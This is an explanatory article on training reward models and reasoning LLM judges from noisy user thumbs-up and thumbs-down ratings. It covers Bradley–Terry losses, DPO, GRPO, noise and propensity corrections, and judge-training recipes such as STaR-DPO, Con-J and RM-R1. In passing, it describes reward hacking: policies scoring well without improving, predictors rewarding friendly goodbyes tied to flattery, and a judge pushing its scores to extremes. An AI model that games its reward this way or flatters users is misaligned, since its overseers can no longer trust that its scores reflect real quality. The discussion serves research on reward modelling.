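# Generative Reward Models and Noisy User Feedback: Using Reasoning LLM Judges to Build Preference Pairs

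## Basics of reward models, user ratings and preference pairs

A reward model grades the answers of a language model, called the policy, which is then trained to produce more of the kind of answer that earns a high grade. Most reward models output a single number per answer and are called scalar reward models, or discriminative reward models in some papers. A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes its grade in words, usually after giving reasons. Some companies that run chatbots now use judges to interpret users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are attractive as training data because they come directly from the product's users, but they are noisy and not in the format that the usual training methods require.

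### Why a policy needs a grader

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then rambles about state governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through later stages of training, answers in two sentences.

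Some of that improvement comes from imitation, in which people write good answers and the model learns to predict them token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Imitation helps less when nobody can spell out a good answer in advance, as with tone or how much detail to include. Training with a grader avoids this problem. The policy produces whole answers, the grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the good ones and lowers that of the bad ones, so the policy also learns what to avoid.

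When the grader has learned from human preferences, the whole arrangement goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its weak point is that the grade only approximates what people want. A policy under enough pressure can find answers that score well without being any better, a failure known as reward hacking. The standard precaution is to charge the policy for drifting. Training maximises

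expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the reference is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' answer probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the penalty keeps the policy close to the sort of answer on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

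### Fitting a scalar model to pairs

It is often easier to get people to compare two answers than to get an expert to write one. The usual training data for a scalar reward model are therefore preference pairs: a prompt, two answers to it, and a mark on the better one. Turning such marks into scores takes a rule that connects the two, and the field borrowed one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

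P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is 0.69. So the model predicts that people will prefer A about 69 times in 100. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give exactly the same prediction, because only the difference enters the rule. A score of 1.2 on its own has no meaning.

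To build the scorer, engineers take a language model and add a small layer that reads its internal state at the last token and outputs one number. They then adjust the model to make the human choices in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

In the example, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the human chose A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the human chose B. The size of the loss's slope determines how much a pair changes the scores. It is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so a label that contradicts the model has more than twice the effect of one that agrees with it. This is useful when the model is wrong, but it also gives mistaken labels disproportionate influence.

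Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the rule suits contests in which the same players meet repeatedly. They cite a public chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling, an answer is typically compared with one other answer, once, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer. The rule still works because a neural network predicts the score from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error under smoothness assumptions.

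They also argue that the Bradley–Terry rule is optional. To pick the best of several samples, for example, a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, and an ordinary yes-or-no classifier that scores one answer at a time can do that too. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists two standard ways to train a scalar model: the Bradley–Terry loss for pairs, and binary cross-entropy (the usual loss for yes-or-no labels) for individually labeled answers. With the second, a team could fit a scalar model directly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without pairs or a judge, but the model would learn to predict all the clicks, including those the answers didn't deserve.

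### The same comparison in words

A judge receives the same material, a prompt and two answers, and returns text. The standard instructions come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for chatbots. Under these instructions, the model should act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It should ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It should write a short explanation, then give its verdict as A, B, or C (for a tie) in a fixed format that a program can read. The user's question and the two answers come after the instructions, with markers at the start and end of each.

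*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives a full example in which a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is a sentence that lists sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals. The paper's trained judge first rates A as thin and B as more detailed. It then identifies that B names three species when the user asked for two, and picks A. An untrained judge given the same prompt goes through the list of criteria, repeatedly credits B with more detail, and picks B.

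The rationale is the explanation the judge gives before its verdict. Here it makes the untrained judge's mistake easy to find. The judge counted extra detail as a merit when the user had asked for less. Scores of 0.4 and 1.2 would have recorded the same wrong preference, but the engineer would have had to guess the cause.

Mahan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of judge by their output. An answer-only judge goes straight to the token for its verdict. A reasoning judge writes a rationale first, so that the verdict depends on the prompt, the two answers and the rationale together. Either can yield a number as well as a letter. One can read off the probability that the model gives to the token "A", or run the judge many times and count the votes (Mahan and colleagues took 32 samples). If p is the resulting probability that A is better, the Bradley–Terry rule run backwards gives

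r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p)).

A judge that picks A with probability 0.69 has in effect scored A 0.8 higher than the alternative, the same gap as in the scalar example. This conversion lets a judge replace a scalar model in training.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* popularised the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023 and tested the idea systematically. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons where neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. GPT-4 was a general-purpose model working from a good prompt, but the paper also reports promising early results from training a smaller model, Vicuna-13B, on users' votes to act as a judge. In 2024 several groups trained judges to reason before giving a verdict. A Google team did this for mathematical reasoning in *Generative Verifiers*, using full reference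 solutions. Mahan and colleagues did it for general preferences at the same time and needed only the human choices, from which the judge learned to produce its own rationales.

### One answer or two

A judge can also grade a single answer, say on a scale from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes the tradeoffs between grading answers and comparing them. Comparing every pair can take many more judgments, since ten answers need ten grades but make 45 possible pairs. However, grades can miss small differences between similar answers, and they tend to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. In that paper's tests, GPT-4's single grades, converted into comparisons, matched human choices nearly as well as its direct comparisons, but with more ties.

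User feedback also comes as either preference pairs or single ratings. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows each visitor two anonymous answers side by side and asks for a vote, which produces a true preference pair. A thumbs-up in an ordinary product is a rating of the one answer the user saw, called point-wise feedback in the papers. A user may give a thumbs-up when a much better answer exists, or a thumbs-down when the request was impossible and no model could have answered better. The two main training methods in the work on judges can't use single ratings directly, so the ratings must first be converted into preference pairs.

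Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method of Rafailov and colleagues. It needs a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and it trains the policy on them without a separate reward model. The trick is to treat the policy itself as the scorer. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the frozen reference does, and these scores go into the Bradley–Terry loss:

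loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) )

where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the policy and the reference, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, both given the same prompt. The "same prompt" is essential. The exact score contains a further term that depends only on the prompt and is very expensive to compute, and it disappears when one subtracts the score of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt. A lone thumbs-up leaves nothing to subtract.

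A separate scalar reward model is less strict about this. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, so a liked answer to one question and a disliked answer to another could in principle make a training pair for it. (Two strangers with different standards may have made the clicks, of course.)

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, needs prompts and a grader that can score any answer on demand. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of an older algorithm, PPO, which has to train a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets its baseline from the answers themselves. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the grader scores each, and each answer's advantage is

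(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Four answers with rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.28, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, while the middle two affect training only through the drift penalty. In the original experiments, each group had 64 answers.

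GRPO cannot use a stored thumbs-up directly. It compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, and with only one answer, the two are always equal, so the comparison gives no signal. More importantly, the policy generates new answers at every step, and no user has rated them. Old ratings can therefore only help build or correct the grader.

### From clicks to a trained policy

A team typically starts by collecting ratings together with the conversations they belong to, then builds or chooses a judge. The judge reads each rated answer and assesses whether the rating was deserved, and the team drops or corrects the ratings that look wrong. For each remaining rating, the team obtains a better or worse answer to the same prompt, and the two answers form a preference pair. The team compares the judge and the pairs with human opinion and tests them for known biases. It then trains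 the policy and monitors the behaviour of real users, because offline scores can rise while the product gets worse.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes most of this sequence in a deployed system that answers medical questions. The judge first analyses an answer under headings such as correctness, completeness and usefulness, then predicts whether the user liked it. To get a second answer for the pair, the system either samples again or rewrites the original, damaging a strength or fixing a weakness. Another judging step checks the pairs. The team then trains a scalar reward model on them with the Bradley–Terry loss, and that model supplies the reward.

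So the judge in this system only prepares data. In the other arrangement, the judge grades the policy's answers directly during training, which takes more compute. With 64 answers per group, a reasoning judge that grades answers one at a time has to write 64 rationales for every prompt at every step, while a scalar model reads each answer once and outputs a number. The choice also affects what the policy can exploit, because the policy trains against a scalar model's approximation of the judge's preferences in the first arrangement and against the judge itself in the second.

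## What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down measures

A click reflects an answer's quality only if the user forms an opinion of the answer, decides to rate it, and presses the button it deserves. Most users never press anything. Those who do aren't typical, and some of their clicks don't match the answer's quality. These problems have different remedies. Collecting more clicks makes up for a low response rate, but it doesn't make the people who respond more typical or their clicks more accurate.

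### Few users respond

*Quark Medical Alignment*, a paper from a team at Alibaba, reports that only 1.33% of users in the control group of an online test clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At that rate, a product needs about 750,000 users to get ratings from 10,000 of them.

Users can also react in words, by thanking the chatbot or complaining in their next message. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such reactions in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 10,000 exchanges and had a language model classify each follow-up message. About 82% of the messages carried no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers also read a smaller sample themselves and found that most of the messages without feedback were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

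In WildChat, complaints outnumber praise by 17 to 1, while 57% of the Quark users who clicked gave positive feedback. Neither figure estimates the share of answers that were good. The products differ, but how the feedback was collected probably matters too, since people seldom type a compliment to a chatbot and a thumbs-up takes one tap.

A tempting fix for sparse ratings is to count silence as dislike. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain what goes wrong. They write the feedback in the log as

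Y = Y* × T

where Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer, T is 1 if the user acts on such opinions, and Y is 1 if a like (or a copy, or a share) appears in the log. A zero can therefore come from a user who disliked the answer or from one who liked it and did nothing. Suppose 70% of users like an answer and 10% act. Then 7% leave a like and 93% leave nothing, and 63 of those 93 liked the answer. If 60% act, only 28 of the 58 silent users liked it. The paper's own example is that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A model that reads silence as dislike will learn that casual conversation is bad.

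To measure how much misreading silence matters, the researchers took three public datasets with known ratings, simulated which satisfied users would act, and trained scorers on the feedback that remained visible. Scorers that counted silence as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, estimates how likely each silent case is to be a dislike or a satisfied user who didn't act, and it explained 31%, 52% and 79%. Real users may behave less regularly than simulated ones, and ImplicitRM treats every like as genuine, so it cannot correct for mistaken clicks.

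### Who rates, and when

People tend to rate answers they feel strongly about, so the rated answers include too many that delighted or annoyed users and too few of the ordinary ones that a reward model will mostly have to score. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats differences between users as a source of confounding, because a user's characteristics can affect both their prompts and their ratings. For example, if programmers rated more harshly than other people, a reward model could learn to underrate code. Collecting ratings from more users helps somewhat. Peng and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, and the one with ten times as many distinct users produced better reward models.

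The most detailed account of what such data do to a model is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained its main reward model on annotators' comparisons. It also trained classifiers on production data, each of which predicts one user reaction from the conversation and the latest answer, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or another message within ten minutes. The team found four distortions in these predictions, although the thumbs-up predictor had looked like a usable reward in a small study, where its scores tended to agree with the main reward model's about which versions were better.

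When a chatbot asks a clarifying question, users tend to give the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows instead. The question gets no credit, even though it may have made that answer possible, so the predictors favour long answers over clarifying questions.

Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore learns to detect these pleasantries as well as approval. Nie and colleagues connect this with OpenAI's problem of flattery in ChatGPT.

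The ratio of likes to dislikes also varies by type of task. Romantic role-play and image generation, for example, have quite different ratios. A predictor can do well by recognising the task and predicting its usual rating, without assessing the answer. A user's pleasure or irritation from earlier in the conversation also affects the rating. The predictors relied too heavily on those earlier signs of satisfaction and too little on the latest answer.

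The harm from each distortion depends on how the team uses the predictor. The task and the earlier conversation are the same for every answer to a given prompt, so a bonus for a cheerful user or a popular task cancels out when GRPO compares answers within a group, though it still weakens the pressure on the predictor to learn about quality. The policy does control whether it asks a clarifying question or adds a warm goodbye, so reinforcement learning will change how often it does these things to raise its reward. Meta's team used the thumbs-up and continuation predictors only as extra scores when ranking sampled answers for the training set, and chose not to use any of these predictors as a direct reward.

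### How often the click is wrong

All of this can happen even when users click the button they intend to. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a friendly goodbye may mean it. But users also dislike good answers and like bad ones. To estimate how often, the Quark team checked a random sample of clicks and judged 96% of the likes reasonable, but only 76% of the dislikes.

Take 10,000 clicks, split 57 to 43 between likes and dislikes as in the control group. (The 57% there is a share of users, so this assumes that clicks divide in the same way.)

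| | Clicks | Reasonable | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 5,700 | 5,472 | 228 |
| Dislikes | 4,300 | 3,268 | 1,032 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,740 | 1,260 |

About one click in eight is misleading, and 82% of the misleading clicks are dislikes. A team that can check only some of the clicks should therefore check mostly dislikes. It can't discard them all, because the 3,268 dislikes that aren't misleading provide most of what it knows about its bad answers.

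One in eight is low for preference data. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the usual share of wrong preference pairs at 20% to 40%. To measure the effect of these errors, they treated a large reward model's labels as correct, corrupted a chosen share of them, and trained a small policy on the result with DPO. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the policy's win rate against its starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A stronger drift penalty didn't help, but dropping low-confidence pairs did for some kinds of noise.

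That experiment is reassuring only if errors are spread across topics. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise and found little difference between them, but all three were either random or fell mostly on pairs of similar quality. None was concentrated on one topic, as users' errors sometimes are. In WildChat, Peng and colleagues noticed people complaining when a chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request. They corrected about 572 such labels in a dataset of 186,000, or 0.3%. When they left the errors in, their smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a correct refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The model had apparently learned to give refusals lower scores in general. These labels came from written complaints, but a thumbs-down on a correct refusal would have the same effect.

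Noisy labels are also bad for testing a reward model. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair of answers, then trained a reward model on one randomly chosen opinion per pair. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the model's accuracy rose from 66.8% before training to 71.0% after. Measured against single opinions, it rose only from 59.0% to 60.2%. A team that tests its reward model against raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could easily miss a real improvement.

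### Correcting the loss

A team can change the training loss so that label errors and uneven response rates cancel out on average, rather than inspecting clicks one by one. Wang, Pan and colleagues introduced CausalRM in 2026 to do this for clicks, copies and upvotes. It combines a loss that models how labels go wrong with a weight based on each answer's propensity, meaning the probability that a user rates it. They report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, for policies trained with the resulting reward models.

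Both corrections are older than language models, and a small example can show their standard forms. Suppose a chatbot gives 5,000 factual answers, of which 4,000 are good, and 5,000 coding answers, of which 2,000 are good. Users rate 2% of the factual answers and 10% of the coding answers. A user who rates a good answer has a 20% chance of clicking dislike, and a user who rates a bad one has a 10% chance of clicking like.

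| | Factual | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad answers rated | 80 and 20 | 200 and 300 |
| Likes and dislikes recorded | 66 and 34 | 190 and 310 |

In total the log holds 256 likes among 600 clicks, or 43%, though 60% of the answers were good.

Start with the flips. Let ℓ(1) be the ordinary loss for an answer that deserves a like and ℓ(0) the loss for one that deserves a dislike. Call the two flip rates a (a deserved like turns into a dislike, here 0.2) and b (a deserved dislike turns into a like, here 0.1). The aim is to find replacement losses, L(like) and L(dislike), that average out to the right value whichever way the click went:

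(1 − a) × L(like) + a × L(dislike) = ℓ(1)

b × L(like) + (1 − b) × L(dislike) = ℓ(0)

These are two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

L(like) = [(1 − b) × ℓ(1) − a × ℓ(0)] / (1 − a − b)

L(dislike) = [(1 − a) × ℓ(0) − b × ℓ(1)] / (1 − a − b).

With the example's rates, each like counts as 1.29 deserved likes minus 0.29 deserved dislikes, and each dislike counts as 1.14 deserved dislikes minus 0.14 deserved likes. For the factual answers, this gives 66 × 1.286 − 34 × 0.143 = 80 good answers, which matches the true number among those users rated. The same calculation gives 200 for coding, so the corrected share of good answers is 280 out of 600, or 47%.

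The remaining gap arises because users rate 10% of coding answers but only 2% of factual ones. Each factual click therefore represents 50 answers (1/0.02), and each coding click represents 10 (1/0.10). Weighting the 80 factual and 200 coding clicks on good answers this way gives 80 × 50 + 200 × 10 = 6,000 good answers out of 10,000, which is the true 60%.

The arithmetic works because the example supplies the flip rates and the propensities. A real team has to get them from somewhere.

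Flip rates can come from an audit like Quark's, but the audit's percentages have to be converted first. The audit found that 24% of dislikes and 4% of likes were unreasonable. Those are shares of clicks, while a is a share of the answers that deserved a like. If every unreasonable click should have gone the other way, then the answers that deserved a like are the 5,472 with reasonable likes plus the 1,032 with unreasonable dislikes, or 6,504 in total. That makes a 1,032/6,504, or 16%. Likewise, b is 228/3,496, or 6.5%. Using 24% and 4% instead would overcorrect the likes. The converted rates still depend on the assumption that every unreasonable click should have gone the other way, which may not hold, because some unreasonable dislikes may have been given to mediocre answers that deserved neither a like nor a dislike.

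*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) tests a correction of this kind on mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. It first uses flip rates that the experimenters set, then rates estimated for an existing reward model. With the estimated rates, accuracy improved by up to 6.7 percentage points. Most chat responses can't be checked by a program, so their flip rates depend on who does the audit.

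The correction also becomes less reliable as noise grows. As clicks become closer to random, the divisor 1 − a − b shrinks towards zero, which magnifies every error in the estimated rates. The negative terms let a model flexible enough to memorise individual clicks push L(like) down without limit by continually raising a liked answer's score.

The company's logs include the answers nobody rated, which helps in estimating propensities. But every kind of answer needs some chance of being rated, because no weight can recover a group with no clicks. Small chances also cause problems, because they give each click a large weight. In the example, the uneven weights make 600 clicks about as informative as 333 equally weighted ones, and one careless click on a factual answer counts 50 times.

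The propensity model must also account for whatever drives people to rate, which is a harder requirement to meet. Weighting could in principle offset the cluster of ratings at friendly endings, because position in the conversation is recorded, but the user's private satisfaction is not. Suppose users rate 5% of 2,000 good coding answers and 15% of 3,000 bad ones. The ratings then cover 100 good answers and 450 bad ones, so 18% of the rated answers are good when the true share is 40%. The log shows only that users rate 11% of coding answers, and dividing every click by 0.11 scales both groups equally and leaves the share at 18%. This is a problem because strong feeling is the reason for rating that Wang, Pan and colleagues set out to correct for.

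Simulations by Wang, Yang and colleagues give mixed evidence on inverse-propensity weighting used alone. On one dataset, the model trained with weighting explained 6% of the variation in true ratings, half as much as with no correction. On another, it explained 59%, compared with 55% with no correction. Both tests counted missing feedback as dislike, so they are better evidence about the effect of that mistake than about weighting explicit thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

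The flip correction above also assumes that the same two rates apply to every answer. Suppose users wrongly dislike 10% of ordinary good answers but 90% of correct refusals, and one good answer in eight is a refusal. The average rate a is still 20%. For 100 correct refusals, the log holds 10 likes and 90 dislikes, so the corrected loss counts 10 × 1.286 − 90 × 0.143 = 0 of them as good. It counts 100 ordinary good answers as 114. The reward model therefore learns that refusing is always wrong, even though the average over all answers is right.

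*When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, modifies DPO so that the estimated chance that a preference label is reversed depends on the particular pair of answers. Doing the same for thumbs requires estimating whether each answer deserved the thumbs-up or thumbs-down it got, given what the user asked and what the chatbot replied.

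## Building a judge that reasons before its verdict

Engineers can prompt an existing model to act as a judge, but it often judges poorly. They can improve it with preference pairs whose better answer is already known. The labels on these pairs show which answer people preferred but not why, so engineers who want a reasoning judge have to get the rationales elsewhere. The main methods differ in where the rationales come from and what happens to the bad ones.

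### Prompts and bare verdicts

The obvious first improvement to a prompt is to ask for reasons. Mahan and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Asking for reasons raised its accuracy from 52% to 68% on UltraFeedback, a large collection of preference pairs about general requests, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy also rose from 61% to 75% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models that covers ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

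Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, found no such benefit. Adding a rationale left Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on RewardBench at about 77% and lowered Llama 3 8B's from 69% to 59%. Mahan and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 judgments, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, having a small model reason without training it to do so doesn't reliably improve its verdicts.

The next step up is to fine-tune the model on the verdicts alone, which produces an answer-only judge. The loss is

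loss = −log π(v | x, A, B)

where π is the judge's probability, x the prompt, A and B the two answers, and v the letter of the better one. This is ordinary next-token training on a single token. In the experiments of Mahan and colleagues, it brought the same Llama model to 73–74% on UltraFeedback and 79% on RewardBench. A reasoning judge has to beat that to justify the cost of writing a rationale every time.

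### Learning from the judge's own rationales

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is a 2022 method for teaching a model to reason without worked solutions. Applied to judging, it has the model write a rationale and a verdict for every labelled pair. The engineers discard each judgment whose verdict contradicts the label, fine-tune the model on the rest, and repeat. With r for the rationale, the loss is

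loss = −log π(r | x, A, B) − log π(v | x, A, B, r).

Training a judge to imitate correct judgments barely improves it. The STaR judge of Mahan and colleagues scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, about the same as the prompted model. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similarly small effect in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* and suggest a reason. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for some pairs, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for others. A model trained only on correct judgments can lower its loss by learning the wording they share, without getting better at telling which answer has the errors.

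Distillation, which trains the judge on a stronger model's rationales, has a different problem. When Mahan and colleagues trained their judge on GPT-4's rationales, it scored 63% on UltraFeedback and 70% on RewardBench, worse than with a prompt alone. Two more rounds of training on the judge's own samples raised the scores to 72% and 78%. They also trained a judge on justifications that a model wrote after being shown the correct verdict. That judge did well on UltraFeedback but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. They hypothesize that the judge learns to reproduce reasoning that isn't its own on familiar material, but writes something quite different on new material.

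A better approach also uses the judgments that STaR throws away. For each prompt and pair of answers, it forms a preference pair from a judgment that reached the right verdict and one that reached the wrong verdict. DPO then trains the judge to make the first more probable relative to the second. Mahan and colleagues call this STaR-DPO. The resulting judge scored 73.9% on UltraFeedback and 81.9% on RewardBench, and it is the one that noticed the extra species in the ocean-animals example.

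Con-J, a method from Ye and colleagues, uses the same principle and adds a way to get contrasting judgments when the model keeps giving the same verdict. It processes each labelled pair as follows.

1. Write a neutral prompt with the question and both answers, and ask for a rationale and the number of the better answer.
2. Sample eight judgments.
3. Use the label to sort them. Judgments with the right verdict are positive, and those with the wrong verdict or no clear verdict are negative.
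4. Match positives with negatives. Eight judgments give up to four pairs, if they split evenly.
5. Prompt the model twice more with a hint, once naming the better answer correctly and once naming the wrong one, and ask for a rationale each time. This gives one more pair.
6. Train on all these pairs as if both judgments were responses to the neutral prompt.

The loss is the DPO loss applied to judgments instead of answers, plus a term that trains the judge to imitate the positive judgments. This term is the negative log-probability of each positive judgment, multiplied by one millionth.

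Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B this way on 50,000 to 120,000 human preferences in each of three areas. The accuracies show how much the contrast and the hints contribute.

| | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Imitating correct judgments only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Contrast without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Full Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

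Without hints, the method gets nothing from a pair on which all eight judgments agree, which includes the pairs the model always gets wrong.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning treats the judge as a policy. The judge writes a group of judgments on a labelled pair, and each judgment gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not. GRPO then adjusts the probability of each judgment's whole text, including the rationale. If six of eight judgments are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct judgment gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

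Some designs use −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict. This makes no difference under GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages. For the same reason, a consistency bonus described by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* had no effect. Correct judgments received an extra point when the judge's majority verdict was right with the answers in both orders. Within a group, either every correct judgment received the bonus or none did, so it only raised their reward from 1 to 2, which left the advantages unchanged.

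The judge writes new judgments at every step, so it trains on the mistakes it makes now. Con-J's judgments all come from the starting model. Raychev and colleagues compared four recipes for a judge with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, on pairs of short stories:

| Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.0% |
| STaR | 60.7% |
| Distilled rationales from a 32B model | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

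The labels in this test came from another judge, a 32B model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. The 83.2% therefore measures how well the small judge predicts the large one's verdicts, and the small judge could agree with readers less often.

The comparison also leaves out the strongest alternative, contrastive training, which Huang and colleagues did include. In their version, a separate critic model writes a rationale for whichever verdict the judge did not give, so every labelled pair yields a right judgment and a wrong one. On RewardBench, Llama 3 8B scored 83.2% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.3% with this method, against 84.1% and 85.3% with GRPO on the same preference data. A team that finds reinforcement learning too cumbersome may therefore lose only a point or two by using DPO on contrasting judgments.

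### What the 2025 designs add

A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts has to work out for itself what to write first. Several designs from 2025 give it more structure. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built on Google's Gemma-2-27B. It first writes principles suited to the request, then uses them to criticise each answer, then scores each answer from 1 to 10. The principles help only if they are good. When GPT-4o used principles it had written itself on RewardBench's hard chat questions, its accuracy went from 76.1% to 75.9%. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores, it rose to 77.8%. Training teaches DeepSeek-GRM to write useful principles, and removing them from the finished system lowered its average over several benchmarks from 69.9% to 67.5%.

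The judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) begins by classifying the request. For mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, its instructions are to solve the problem itself before looking for the better answer. For chat, including safety questions, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion and justifies its choice. In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone chooses a bare list of eleven symptoms because it is comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gives accuracy 40% of the weight, marks down the list for two of its symptoms, and chooses the other answer, which explains each symptom.

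In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) widen the range of prompts that can supply training data. They turn prompts with or without checkable answers into judging tasks where the correct verdict is known. They report that their judges improve by learning to outline criteria, write their own reference answer for comparison, and recheck whether the answers are correct. RM-R1's prompt spells out similar steps.

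Most of these systems also give the judge some examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Chen and colleagues used about 8,700 rationales from stronger models. They report RewardBench accuracy for a 32B judge as they add each ingredient:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.5% |
| + rubrics | 90.1% |
| + classifying the request | 90.8% |
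| + starter rationales | 91.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, although it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. The starter rationales also made training steadier. Without them, a 14B judge's reward dropped sharply near the end of the run.

Think-J shows that a few examples can be enough to fine-tune a judge that reasons before its verdict. Huang and colleagues took 10,000 preference pairs and kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three tries. After they removed near-duplicates and doubtful labels, 707 pairs were left, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rationales. Fine-tuning on these raised Llama 3 8B from 68.8% to 76.5% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.1%, compared with 80.8% when applied directly to the original model.

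DeepSeek-GRM's starter rationales come from untrained models, as in STaR, but the selection is stricter. Liu and colleagues drop wrong judgments, along with any question on which every sample was right, since it is too easy to teach much. For difficult questions, they tell the model in the prompt which answer is best, similar to Con-J's hints. They noticed that judgments written with this help sometimes skip the analysis, especially on reasoning problems, where asserting the conclusion is quicker than deriving it.

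Papers agree less about what to reward besides the verdict. Think-J subtracts half a point from the judge's reward for breaking the output format. Without this penalty, the accuracy of its 32B judge fell from 90.5% to 79.4%. Chen and colleagues found that a format reward made no significant difference, and think the starter rationales had already taught the format. Think-J can also reward the judge for stating how strongly it prefers the winner, on a scale from 1 to 3. At a low weight, this raised the 32B judge's accuracy by one percentage point and lowered the 7B judge's by about the same amount. A higher weight made both much worse. Huang and colleagues kept the scale short because the judge tended to push its scores to the extremes during training, which is a form of reward hacking.

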